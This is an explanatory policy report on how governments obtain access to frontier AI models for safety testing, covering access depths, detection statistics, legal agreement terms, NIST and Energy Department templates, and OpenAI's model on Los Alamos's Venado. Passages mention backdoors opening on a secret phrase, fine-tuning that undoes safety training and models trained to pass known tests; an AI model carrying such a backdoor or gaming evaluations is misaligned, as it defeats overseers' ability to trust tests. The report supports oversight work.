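# Public-private partnerships in scientific AI and government access to frontier models for safety testing

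## What government evaluators need from an AI company

In a public-private partnership in science, a public body and a company agree to share data, machines, money or, more recently, AI models that one of them lacks. Governments have made such agreements for decades with companies such as drug makers, computer makers and gene-sequencing firms. Since 2024 they have also made them with developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of the new agreements support research. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, use OpenAI's models in their work. Other agreements let a government office test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, often before the company releases it.

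Government access to a frontier model for safety testing is less like a public laboratory's access for research than it looks. Even if a laboratory can get a model by agreement to do chemistry, it doesn't necessarily follow that a government can get one by agreement to find out whether it is dangerous.

Use access is permission to apply a model to one's own work. A chemist with use access needs good answers to her own questions, and the safeguards for ordinary customers will rarely trouble her. Her laboratory could use the model every day for years and still know little about its worst behaviour. Evaluation access is permission, together with the practical means, to test a model for dangerous abilities or faults. An evaluator has to find out what the model would do for other people, including a patient attacker who has weeks to get round its refusals. To do that, the evaluator needs things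 the chemist does not: a copy that does not refuse, a very large number of queries, time before the release date, and somebody at the company who will answer questions.

Two small government offices do much of the testing. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, under a plan that NIST (2025) attributed to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In 2026 it became CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its remit as voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. The new name matches an executive order of 29 September 2026 that made "Super Intelligence" the federal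 government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The British office, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

The other public partners are scientific or medical. The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, most run by contractors. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Publicly funded institutes in genomics and protein modelling have worked with companies on shared data, and a British hospital trust has done so with patient records.

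### Access, audit and control

An agreement can give the public side three different kinds of right, and announcements tend to run them together.

An access right lets the holder reach the thing itself. CAISSI's agreements are an example: NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports that developers "frequently" give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. (Frequently is not always, and since the agreements are voluntary a developer can presumably decline.)

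An audit right lets the holder inspect records, systems or conduct, and check the other party's claims about them. Nuclear inspection is the standard comparison. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities in person.

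A control right lets the holder restrict, delay, suspend or stop what the other side does. Drug regulators have this right because a company may not sell a new drug until they approve it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that this approval became mandatory only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, which killed over 100 people.

A body can have one of these without the others. Nuclear inspectors, for example, can examine a reactor and report what they find, but they cannot order it to shut down.

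### Depths of access

Evaluators describe their access to an AI model as black-box, grey-box or white-box, depending on how much of the model's internals they can reach, but their definitions vary. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class its simpler forms as grey-box. It is clearer to describe access by what an evaluator can do.

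The shallowest form of access lets evaluators only send queries and read the replies. Brundage and colleagues, describing practice up to December 2025, found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a select few got in early or saw more. Queries can prove that a danger exists, for example by getting a model to write a working exploit, but they are very poor at proving that a danger is absent. Casper and colleagues made this case in 2024, when outside testers of the leading closed models had, as far as anyone knew, little beyond queries and a summary document. There are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so evaluators have to guess which prompts matter, and without further assumptions no finite number of queries guarantees anything about the rest. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to do well on them.

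*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum needed for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about how the system behaves, whatever its internals. That seems right, since an evaluator who could inspect the internals but not query the system would be badly placed too. It is also compatible with Casper and colleagues' complaint.

A version with reduced safeguards helps evaluators see what a model can do. When the public version refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, evaluators cannot tell whether the model is unable to explain it or the safeguards blocked the answer. Training out the refusals and switching off the filters reveals the underlying ability, which is roughly what an attacker would have after beating the safeguards. Evaluators still need the ordinary version to test how well the safeguards hold. It is also not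 obvious that the model they test is the one the company later sells. Brundage and colleagues expect evaluators to verify that match only in audits that last months and examine the model's internals.

Ordinary prompting does not bring out some of a model's abilities, even when nothing blocks them. Evaluators can look for these abilities if they are allowed to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further on examples they choose. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small number of harmful examples undid most of a language model's safety training. Charnock and colleagues value fine-tuning because it gives a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do. However, with enough examples the evaluator may be teaching the model a skill it did not have. A failed attempt may also only mean that the evaluator chose bad settings, since developers themselves can take weeks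 or months to find good ones.

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a prompt. Evaluators who can read them can study what the model represents as well as what it outputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to its user. An evaluator who could only query the model might compare many replies to conservative and liberal users and find no pandering. It would be much stronger evidence against sycophancy if a classifier trained on the activations could not distinguish the two groups of users, since a model can hardly tailor its answers to a fact it does not represent. Evaluators can also alter the activations directly to trigger failures that their own prompts would have missed. Casper and colleagues call these methods imperfect, and a classifier may find nothing simply because it is a poor classifier.

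An evaluator who has the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can do all of this without asking the company. There are no rate limits, the company does not see the tests, and the evaluator can return to the same model a year later if somebody doubts the result. Casper and colleagues describe a close alternative, "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the company's servers but cannot copy the weights. Companies have reason to prefer this, because stolen weights work without any of the safeguards the company built around them. Even with the weights, an evaluator would still not know how the company made them, what tools and filters surround the model in the finished product, or what other models the company is running in-house.

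Evaluators need access to a company's training records and staff. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access, and it covers training data, code, internal test results and documentation. Brundage and colleagues add records of computing use, decision logs and interviews. Such material can show that a company published only its favorable results, or that it mainly ignores its release checklist in practice. Evaluators often get only a limited form of this access. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated a model for OpenAI, it had to trust the company's attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Charnock and colleagues cite this attestation as an example of minimal disclosure.

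Another drawback of records is that the company wrote them. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance. They expect auditors at the second level to miss undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud, even with months of work, partial access to internals and interviews across several departments. Only the fourth level aims to detect determined deception, and in January 2026 they judged it infeasible.

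### The odds of missing a rare behaviour

The weakness of plain querying is easy to put in numbers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous response to one prompt in 10,000, and an evaluator draws prompts at random from the same population. Each prompt then has a 0.9999 chance of producing nothing alarming. If the prompts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all produce nothing is 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times:

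- 3,000 prompts: 0.9999^3000 ≈ 0.74, so the evaluator misses the behaviour about 74% of the time.
- 30,000 prompts: 0.9999^30000 ≈ 0.05, so the evaluator misses it about 5% of the time.

If an evaluator sends a model 3,000 prompts and gets no dangerous responses, the result rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 1,000. The test could therefore miss a rate of one in 10,000, which would produce about 1,000 dangerous responses daily in a service that handles ten million such prompts a day.

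Running more queries makes evaluators less likely to miss a bad behaviour, but it is usually better to write prompts that trigger it more often. If an evaluator has some idea where the trouble lies and writes prompts that trigger it once in 100 tries, 300 prompts reduce the chance of missing it to about 5%. Much of the value of deeper access is that it helps evaluators write such prompts. Training records point to subjects worth probing, and a version with reduced safeguards stops refusals from masking the behaviour. With the weights, or equivalent access to the model's gradients, a program can calculate which changes to a prompt make the bad response more likely and use them to guide its search.

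Evaluators can also learn more from each query if the company discloses log-probabilities, the scores the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. A prompt may have a small chance of producing a dangerous reply, and a single harmless sample would not reveal that chance. With log-probabilities, an evaluator can calculate how likely a particular dangerous reply is without waiting for it to appear. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls this the query's "elicitation probability." The highest elicitation probabilities in a sample grow in a regular way as the sample gets larger, so the paper's method can use 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest among 100,000. The forecasts are sensitive to the choice of test queries.

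In a targeted search, the evaluator picks prompts because they are likely to cause problems, so the share that do is not an estimate of how often ordinary users will encounter those problems. A government that wants to know both whether a behaviour exists and how common it is needs both targeted and random tests. Random querying will not find some faults at any scale. For example, neither 30,000 nor 30 million random prompts will reveal a backdoor that opens only on one secret phrase.

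### Six questions for any agreement

The same six questions apply whether a public body is dealing with a company over a model, a machine or patient records.

1. What could the public partner see? For a model, the depths above are the possible answers, and "access" in a press release may mean any of them.

2. Who could see it? Deep access is worth little to a body that lacks the people to use it. CAISSI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an audit at their lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the next level $1 million or more, so that budget would stretch to about ten of the latter if CAISSI did nothing else. They think private auditors should do most of this work under public supervision, partly because governments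 struggle to hire and keep the specialists.

3. When could they see it? The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues, who judge that three weeks or less rarely leaves time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Starting earlier has its own problem, since the company may change the model before release.

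4. On whose machines? On the company's servers, the company may be able to watch the tests and learn from them. On the government's, the weights have to travel, and somebody has to guard them. Secure enclaves, hardware that keeps each side's material hidden from the other, are an attempt to avoid the choice.

5. Who may publish? Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that they can influence what evaluators publish and when. Silence can come from the government side as well. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, although NIST was still inviting comments on the centre's draft guidance about how to run evaluations.

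6. Who may stop what? The company can usually end a voluntary arrangement. Whether the government can delay a release is a separate matter, and an evaluator who finds something alarming without that power can warn the company, and perhaps the public, and then has to hope.

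## What the legal agreements oblige each side to do

The answers to these six questions depend a good deal on the kind of document the two sides signed. A US agency dealing with an AI company has four usual choices: a memorandum of understanding, a cooperative research and development agreement, a procurement contract, or the company's terms of service.

### Four kinds of agreement

A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a written statement of what two parties intend to do together. It is quick to sign and usually cannot be enforced in court. The US AI Safety Institute used MoUs for its testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and the Department of Energy (DOE) later signed MoUs with AI companies for its Genesis Mission research programme. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing*, each memorandum "establishes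 the framework" for the institute to receive major new models before and after their release. Such a framework is weaker than a duty to provide the models. The announcement does not specify a number of days, a depth of access, or a consequence for sending a model late or not at all.

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside party. *Cooperative research and development agreements* (15 U.S.C. 3710a), which dates from 1986, governs these contracts. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment, facilities and intellectual property, but it cannot pay the outside party. The outside party can contribute any of these and money. CAISI used a CRADA for its work with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for secure evaluation. The duties cover only the research specified in the agreement, so a company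 that signs a CRADA to study batteries takes on no duties to the laboratory for the rest of its business.

That statute excludes procurement contracts by definition. Under a procurement contract, the government is a customer and can specify the model version, the number of queries and the support it expects, and reject a delivery that does not match. A federal agency can also normally end the contract for its own convenience and pay for the work done so far. The vendor has no equivalent right and ordinarily has to keep performing during a dispute. An agency that needed a model to stay available for a year would therefore do better to buy a year of access than to request it as a research partner. But no vendor has to sell the government a version with reduced safeguards, and a contract for office software buys only use access.

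An evaluator can also get access by opening an account. The company writes the terms of service, can usually change them, and enforces them by closing the account. These terms commonly forbid reverse engineering and attempts to bypass safeguards, which make up much of an evaluator's work.

| | MoU | CRADA | Procurement contract | Terms of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce it | Usually nobody, in court | Either signatory, normally after trying to settle | Either side, through the government's contract-disputes procedure | Mainly the company, by cutting off the user |
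| Access | What the company chooses to supply | What the work plan names | What the government specified and paid for | What other customers get |
| Records | None | Results of the joint work | Often cost and billing records | None |
| Inventions | No default; needs a separate agreement | Each side can keep its own; the government gets a free licence | Depends on the patent and data clauses | The company keeps its technology |
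| Publication | No default; often a separate confidentiality agreement | Allowed after review, without confidential material | Depends on the contract | Depends on the terms |
| How it ends | Either side stops | Either side gives notice, often 30 days | On completion, or earlier if the government chooses | The company closes the account or changes the terms |

These are only defaults. A CRADA's work plan could guarantee the government 60 days of access to a version of the model with reduced safeguards, and a badly drafted procurement contract could give it only an ordinary login.

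### NIST's template for AI companies

One public agreement drafted with AI companies in mind is the CRADA template that NIST wrote in 2023 for its AI Safety Institute Consortium. NIST (2023) announced the consortium that November and required members to sign a CRADA to join. NIST (2026) reports that more than 280 organisations joined to develop guidelines and methods for measuring AI. The consortium is separate from the agreements that NIST's testing centre has with individual developers, but its template is the best available evidence of what a US agency thought it could ask AI companies to sign.

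Clause 3.2 requires only "reasonable efforts". A company falls short of that only if it fails to make a sensible attempt, and it could easily defend a delay by saying its engineers were busy with a product launch. Much therefore depends on how specific the work plan is. A shortfall is easy to spot if the plan promises 10,000 queries a day from 1 March, but a breach is hard to define if the plan promises "support for evaluation research".

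Clause 4.1 limits disclosure to what is necessary for the work. This is sensible because an agency cannot leak a secret it never receives and does not have to guard it. But the limit also makes a company's claims harder to check. An evaluator often cannot show why she needs the decision log for a release until she has read it, and the company holding the log makes the first judgement about whether she needs it.

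Clause 4.4 requires the two sides to exchange results. The natural reading is that this covers only the results of the joint research, so a company would not have to share its in-house tests of the same model, even if they answered the evaluator's question. An evaluator who finds a fault has to tell the company, which is usually desirable because only the company can fix it.

Clause 4.5 provides for a 30-day review before publication. This is not a great burden for a paper on measurement methods, since most journals take far longer, but it is a long time to delay a warning about a product that people are already using.

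Clause 4.6 bars the consortium from testing specific models for national security capabilities, which NIST's testing centre exists to test. NIST needs another agreement to test a named company's model for these capabilities, and in practice it has relied on MoUs. The 2026 notice about the consortium may have loosened this restriction a little. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) summarises the notice as allowing national security research in separate groups, with membership at NIST's sole discretion and extra security requirements.

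Clause 5.2 forbids reverse engineering. For most products, this usually means taking the device apart to learn how to build one, but the meaning is much less clear for a language model. An evaluator who reads activations to find out why a model misbehaves, or extracts pieces of the training data to see whether the model memorised them, is studying how it works from the inside, and a company could object to either. An agency that wants to do this kind of work would be wise to have the work plan explicitly permit it.

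Clause 5.3 requires the return of whatever the company contributed. NIST has the same requirement, and the same 30-day exit as clause 6.2, in a consortium agreement for its cybersecurity centre, so neither term is specific to AI. Under that agreement, contributions remain the company's property and go back "as soon as practical" when the agreement ends. If NIST returns a firewall, it can buy another one and repeat the test, but nobody sells a copy of an unreleased model with its refusals trained out, so once that copy goes back, nobody outside the company can check the result.

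Clause 6.2 lets either party leave without cause on 30 days' notice, but the consequences are unequal. If a company leaves, it loses its seat in some working groups, and the agency loses access to the models it was studying.

Clause 7.1 is the one that most clearly helps evaluators. It gives the CRADA precedence over click-through licences, the standard terms a user accepts by ticking a box. Without it, an evaluator could sign in to run a test that the work plan authorises and, by clicking "I agree", promise not to run it. (The clause binds the company, of course, and not the company's automated abuse filter. Somebody would still have to make sure that the filter did not suspend her account.)

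The agreement has since changed. NIST (2026) renamed the body the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026 and required existing members to sign an amendment; NIST makes the current template available to qualifying applicants. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, describes one of the changes. Members may describe their participation publicly only in a fixed paragraph, and they must send opinion pieces to NIST for clearance, presumably to stop companies from implying that the government has endorsed their products. NIST therefore has more control over members' press statements than over their models. The fixed paragraph also includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium", so the consortium is even less of a testing regime than clause 4.6 suggests.

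### The Energy Department's model and the statute

Most of the national laboratories start from a different template. DOE (2016) attached a model CRADA to its order on these agreements, and last amended that order in October 2024. Contractors run most of the laboratories, so the parties to the model agreement are the contractor and the company. DOE approves the agreement and any material change to it.

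The model agreement mainly covers who owns the results of the research. Each side has the first option on its own inventions. In return, the government gets a free, worldwide, irrevocable licence to use every invention made under the agreement. The statute sets much the same terms, but for an invention made solely by the company's own employee it requires the licence only "normally". The government also keeps march-in rights, which let it license certain inventions to others in exceptional circumstances.

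This licence is valuable if the project produces a better battery, but it does very little to give the government access to a frontier model, because it covers only inventions first conceived or first made to work during the project. It does not cover a model that the company trained beforehand at its own expense, and the government gets no right to the weights by doing research with that model. A model that the two sides fine-tune together on laboratory data is a harder case. The order has optional terms for software created under a CRADA, which require the parties to deposit the source code with DOE and give the government a licence. The order's definition of software lists programs, source code, algorithms and formulas, but not weights, so a laboratory that expects to keep the fine-tuned model should probably not rely on it.

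Under the model agreement, the government has unlimited rights in all information that the project generates or the parties supply to it, except information covered by a listed restriction. One restriction covers trade secrets and confidential business information that the company brings to the project, which the laboratory may not disclose without written approval. Another covers Protected CRADA Information, which is information generated by the project that would have counted as a trade secret had it come from a company. The parties can keep this information from the public for up to five years.

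A company may mark its own employees' results as protected, but it needs the laboratory's agreement to mark the laboratory's results. This favours evaluators because, if a laboratory tested a model under this text, the company could not restrict the findings just by marking them as protected. It could still object that a particular finding disclosed one of its trade secrets.

Federal employees can see both kinds of restricted information without signing a confidentiality agreement, because the Trade Secrets Act already makes it a crime for them to leak it. The contractor cannot agree to terms that remove this access. A laboratory that found something alarming could therefore brief federal officials long before it could tell the public.

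The statute allows the five-year limit to be extended to as much as 30 years where the nature of the information means it could reasonably need that long to reach the market. DOE (2026), an order approved on 5 August 2026 to replace the older one, now lets a laboratory and a company request the longer period with a written justification. (The order also moves the standard agreements into a separate guide.) Thirty years may suit nuclear technology, but even five is longer than most AI models stay on sale, so protected results about a model could easily become public only after everyone had stopped using it.

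The model CRADA also requires that products embodying the project's intellectual property be "substantially manufactured in the United States". The statute only requires laboratory directors to give preference to US business units that agree to this. It is unclear what would count as manufacturing a chatbot in the United States. DOE can instead approve a different statement of the benefit to the US economy, and an AI company would probably ask for one.

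Neither text contains a general right to inspect the company. The statute lets the agency reject a CRADA proposed by one of its contractor-run laboratories and requires it to keep a record of all agreements, but gives it no power to enter the company's premises, read its files or question its staff. The model CRADA requires the company to keep records of government property in its custody. For five years after the project, the company must also write an annual report, if DOE asks for one, on how it has used the resulting intellectual property. Both sides disclaim any warranty about the information the project generates.

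A few provisions come closer to giving the government access. An optional clause in DOE's order lets officials visit a company's premises, during business hours and with reasonable notice, to inspect government property that the company holds for the project. They could check on a borrowed spectrometer, for instance, but the clause would not let them into the company's server room. The National Energy Technology Laboratory's template agreement, *Short Form CRADA* (2026), allows each side to post staff to the other's facility to "participate in or observe" the research. An evaluator could learn a lot from a month in a company's office, but the provision covers only the joint research, and the host may refuse a particular person or ask for their removal.

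### A company that leaves after a bad finding

A hypothetical case shows how the NIST clauses work together. Suppose an AI company contributes an unreleased model to the consortium so that NIST can try out a new test for leaks of private data. A test of whether the model helps with cyberattacks would conflict with clause 4.6. A NIST evaluator finds a short string of characters that makes the model recite people's medical records from its training data. The next day, the company gives notice that it is leaving, which it can do without giving a reason. If that day counts as day 1, the agreement runs to the end of day 30, though lawyers could dispute the end date by a day.

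On day 1 the agency still has the model and may keep testing it. It can demand that the company keep making reasonable efforts and hand over the results of its share of the joint work. In exchange, the agency must give the company its own results, including the string. It is not yet allowed to publish. If the evaluator sends the company a draft on day 1, the 30 days of review run alongside the 30 days of notice. If she sends it on day 20, the review lasts until day 49.

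The company may become slow to answer emails during a 30-day notice period. The agency could complain that this is not a reasonable effort, but it would have very little time to do so. DOE's model agreement gives the parties 60 days to settle a dispute themselves before they take it to mediation, so the notice would run out a month before a mediator was involved.

By day 30, a careful evaluator will have rerun the test many times, tried variations on the string, and saved a full log of what the model did. That is the last day she can do any of this. Her demands are the same as on day 1, but the company has only a few hours left in which it could fail to meet them. If she sent out her draft on day 1, the review ends that night.

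The agency must return the model on day 31. It keeps its own findings and may publish them, minus the company's confidential information. The two sides are likely to argue mainly over how much that leaves. The statute forbids disclosing trade secrets obtained from the company, even after the agreement ends. The company would struggle to argue that the sentence "this model recites medical records" reveals a trade secret, but it would have a better case for details of the model's design or the sources of its training data. The evaluator also has her own reasons not to publish the string involved. She would probably publish a short finding and keep a long file private. Readers would have to take the finding on trust, because nobody outside the company could run the test again.

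From day 31 the agency cannot demand anything of the company, including a repair, access to test the repair, a delay to the launch, or information about whether its other models have the same fault. If the company releases the model, the evaluator can open an account like anyone else. But clause 7.1 ended with the agreement, so she must follow the ordinary terms of service, including any ban on the kind of prompting that exposed the fault.

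Some of this would change under a different type of agreement. The company could probably have stopped on day 1 under an MoU, but would ordinarily have had to continue under a procurement contract for a year's access. DOE's model agreement would have required a final report on termination as well as on completion, so there would be an official record, marked to protect confidential information. DOE's *Model Short Form CRADA* (2016) and the NETL version both provide that duties of confidentiality and restrictions on use survive termination, while the company's duty to do the research ends. The surviving terms mostly protect the party that supplied the confidential information, which in model testing is nearly always the company.

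### Whether stronger terms would keep companies out

Companies may sign these agreements because they are weak. A company that can leave in 30 days and withdraw its model risks very little by joining. If the agency insisted on inspecting company files, lawyers might advise companies not to sign, and some access on poor terms is better than none. It also gives the two sides a chance to get used to each other, and a company that has seen an agency keep its secrets for two years may be willing to show it more.

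Easy terms may encourage organisations to take part. Membership of NIST's consortium was voluntary, and hundreds of organisations joined. Easy terms also save time. DOE offers a short-form agreement for projects of up to $2 million on the condition that both sides adopt it as written, and it warns that most changes will probably delay the start. An evaluator who has three weeks before a release may well prefer a weak agreement now to a strong one later.

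The membership figures, however, are weaker evidence than they look, because they count signatures rather than access. NIST invites organisations to contribute expertise, products, data "and/or models", so a developer can be a member without contributing a model. There is also no comparison group, since nobody has offered AI companies a CRADA with a 90-day exit and counted how many refused. When a laboratory has something that companies badly want, the government can ask for more, as DOE did in the 1990s in a CRADA on chip lithography.

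The reply also depends on treating the terms as a package, when some matter much more to companies than others. A developer would understandably refuse to let officials read its training code, but it is harder to see why it would refuse a clause that lets a test already under way continue after a notice to leave, or one that lets the evaluator come back once to check a repair. Neither clause would expose any new secret, and in the invented case either would have left the agency much better off on day 31.

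## Company models inside US national laboratories

Los Alamos National Laboratory has a copy of a company's frontier model on a government computer, which none of these standard agreements promises. The laboratory, in New Mexico, designs nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the US arsenal. Few public bodies are better placed to test a model for dangerous abilities, so it matters whether the laboratory is allowed to.

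### OpenAI on Venado

On 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would work with Microsoft to deploy "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer. The o-series models were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Los Alamos would share the model with NNSA's two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the same day that it would move Venado to a classified network.

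OpenAI and Los Alamos had already been working on a biology study since the previous summer, and the laboratory had helped to assess the reasoning of o1. Scientists across the national laboratories were also using OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications.

The model arrived in May 2025. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), OpenAI's representatives came with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. OpenAI had released o3 to the public the month before, so this was not pre-release access.

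Vox reported that Venado moved to the classified network in August, but Los Alamos National Laboratory said only, on 28 August, that the machine had moved "earlier this year". The laboratory said Venado was now running o3 for researchers at all three laboratories, while NNSA's version of the press release mentioned only the "o-series". The researchers' planned work included studying how plutonium ages and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats".

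Staff use the model from their desktops like any other chatbot, and demand was heavy from the start. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox. The move to the classified network cut off several unclassified projects, which is one reason the laboratory wanted two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision. NNSA (2026) presented the plans for both in July.

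### Who controls the copy

OpenAI and Los Alamos do not state the terms of their agreement in any of these announcements. An evaluator could infer some of the missing details from how the laboratory runs its machines, but not all of them.

If Vox is right about the briefcases, a full copy of o3 went into a government building. That would not make the laboratory the owner of the weights, and neither side has said whether Los Alamos may move them to another machine or keep them when the agreement ends. (NIST's template for AI companies would require the agency to return them.) OpenAI may also have encrypted the weights so that only its own software can load them, in which case the laboratory would have the files but could not use them without that software.

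*Updates and withdrawal.* The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, so OpenAI presumably cannot change the model or switch it off remotely. A new version would have to arrive the same way the first one did. Evaluators can therefore repeat a test later on the same version, but that version may go out of date. In December 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI wrote of "advanced reasoning models" on Venado without naming them, so it is unclear whether anything newer than o3 has arrived. It is also unclear whether OpenAI could demand its model back.

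The closed network should also keep the laboratory's prompts from reaching OpenAI automatically. But OpenAI said that its support for nuclear security work would involve "careful and selective review of use cases", along with advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances. This probably means that OpenAI reviews what the laboratory wants to do with the model, although the wording would also fit a joint review. OpenAI did not say whether its reviewers can read prompts or refuse a use. If OpenAI alone conducts the review, the only oversight that either side has described publicly is the company's oversight of the government.

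*Probing and altering.* Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has said publicly whether laboratory staff may fine-tune o3, read its activations or try to defeat its refusals, which are the permissions an evaluator would care about most. They also haven't said whether the copy on Venado refuses any requests at all. Ordinary safeguards would get in the way at a weapons laboratory, where many legitimate questions would look alarming, so OpenAI may well have relaxed them. If it did, Los Alamos has something close to a reduced-safeguard version but may not have permission to test it as one.

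### What partners promised the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a much larger effort than Venado, which is a single machine. President Trump launched the mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363 to apply AI to American science. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), tells the Energy Department to build a shared platform from federal scientific data, laboratory supercomputers, AI models and automated experiments.

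Section 5(c) requires the energy secretary to write standard agreements for outside partners, including CRADAs and agreements for sharing data and models. The secretary must also settle who owns and may license what the mission produces, set cybersecurity rules for outsiders who use federal data or computers, and vet the people who want access. These precautions are sensible, but they protect the government's assets from its partners. No term provides for testing a partner's model for dangerous abilities or requires the partner to disclose how it trained the model.

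The order requires a yearly report to the president on the scope and outcomes of the partnerships. The first was due by 24 November 2026. The order does not require the report to cover risks from the partners' models.

On 18 December 2025, 24 organisations signed memoranda of understanding with the US Department of Energy. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among them, along with chip makers and cloud companies. Each had answered a request for information or already had a project with the department.

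Memorandums of understanding are seldom binding, and OpenAI's with the Department of Energy sounds light even by that standard. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes a framework for sharing information and coordinating work, with specific projects left to "follow-on agreements". At least some signatories could negotiate the wording. The head of Radical AI, a materials company in New York, told FedScoop that the company "went back and forth" to tailor its memorandum to its own expertise (*Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*, 2025). The department could presumably have raised model testing with the AI developers in the same way, but neither it nor OpenAI mentions doing so.

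Funding and firmer commitments followed in 2026. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reported nearly 300 projects in July, and the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first year's total at 297 by 8 October. An award commits a research team to a project, but it would not normally commit the company whose model the team uses to anything beyond supplying that model.

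OpenAI set out its side on the same July day, in *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026). It promised:

- $4 million of access to Codex, its coding tool, for about 2,000 researchers, or roughly $2,000 each;
- $3 million of model use for two large projects, one on superconductors and one on which scientific problems AI can already help to solve;
- up to $10 million of model use for $2.5 million, a discount of 75%;
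- GPT-Rosalind, a model specialised in biology, for selected researchers with eligible projects;
- wider access to advanced cyber capabilities for selected laboratory staff who work on defence;
- early access to some models and features for "trusted national-laboratory leaders".

Most of these arrangements only let the laboratories use the models, some at a good price. The last comes closest to what a government evaluator needs, because it gives early access to a model and OpenAI mentions evaluations. But its stated purpose is to help the laboratories prepare to use the models effectively, and OpenAI chooses the people, the models and the features. A laboratory leader who noticed something worrying during those weeks could tell the company, but OpenAI does not mention any arrangement for telling CAISI or for delaying the release during an investigation.

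Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reported in October that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, AMD and others were putting $2.4 billion of tools and computing credits into a consortium for the Genesis Mission. Such credits normally pay for work on a company's own servers. Scientists can use the models this way, but the company keeps the weights and logs and can close their accounts.

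### NSPM-11 and the power to switch a model off

The White House released a more forceful document, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June 2026. It tells the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role to give their staff wide access to the best frontier models "without delay". It also gives defence and intelligence officials 120 days to rework their buying procedures so that they can bring in models quickly from several vendors. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive turn from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

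The memorandum's passage on assurance requires more of companies than anything in the Genesis documents. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that their personnel depend on for missions, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

This is a control right, and a strong one, but it covers only the system the government uses. A company could release the same model to the public the next morning and the memorandum would not stop it. For evaluators, the useful part is the ban on unapproved changes, because it makes it more likely that the version an agency tested is the version its staff go on using. (The drawback is that a company that finds a flaw has to ask before it can fix it.)

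Venado probably meets most of this standard already because its network is closed. OpenAI's review of use cases is harder to reconcile with the standard. If OpenAI can veto a use, a company can block weapons scientists from using a system they depend on, which agencies are supposed to rule out under the memorandum. Nobody has said publicly whether the two sides have changed their agreement since June.

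The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency could therefore stop using a company's model but continue testing it, a plausible situation after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year.

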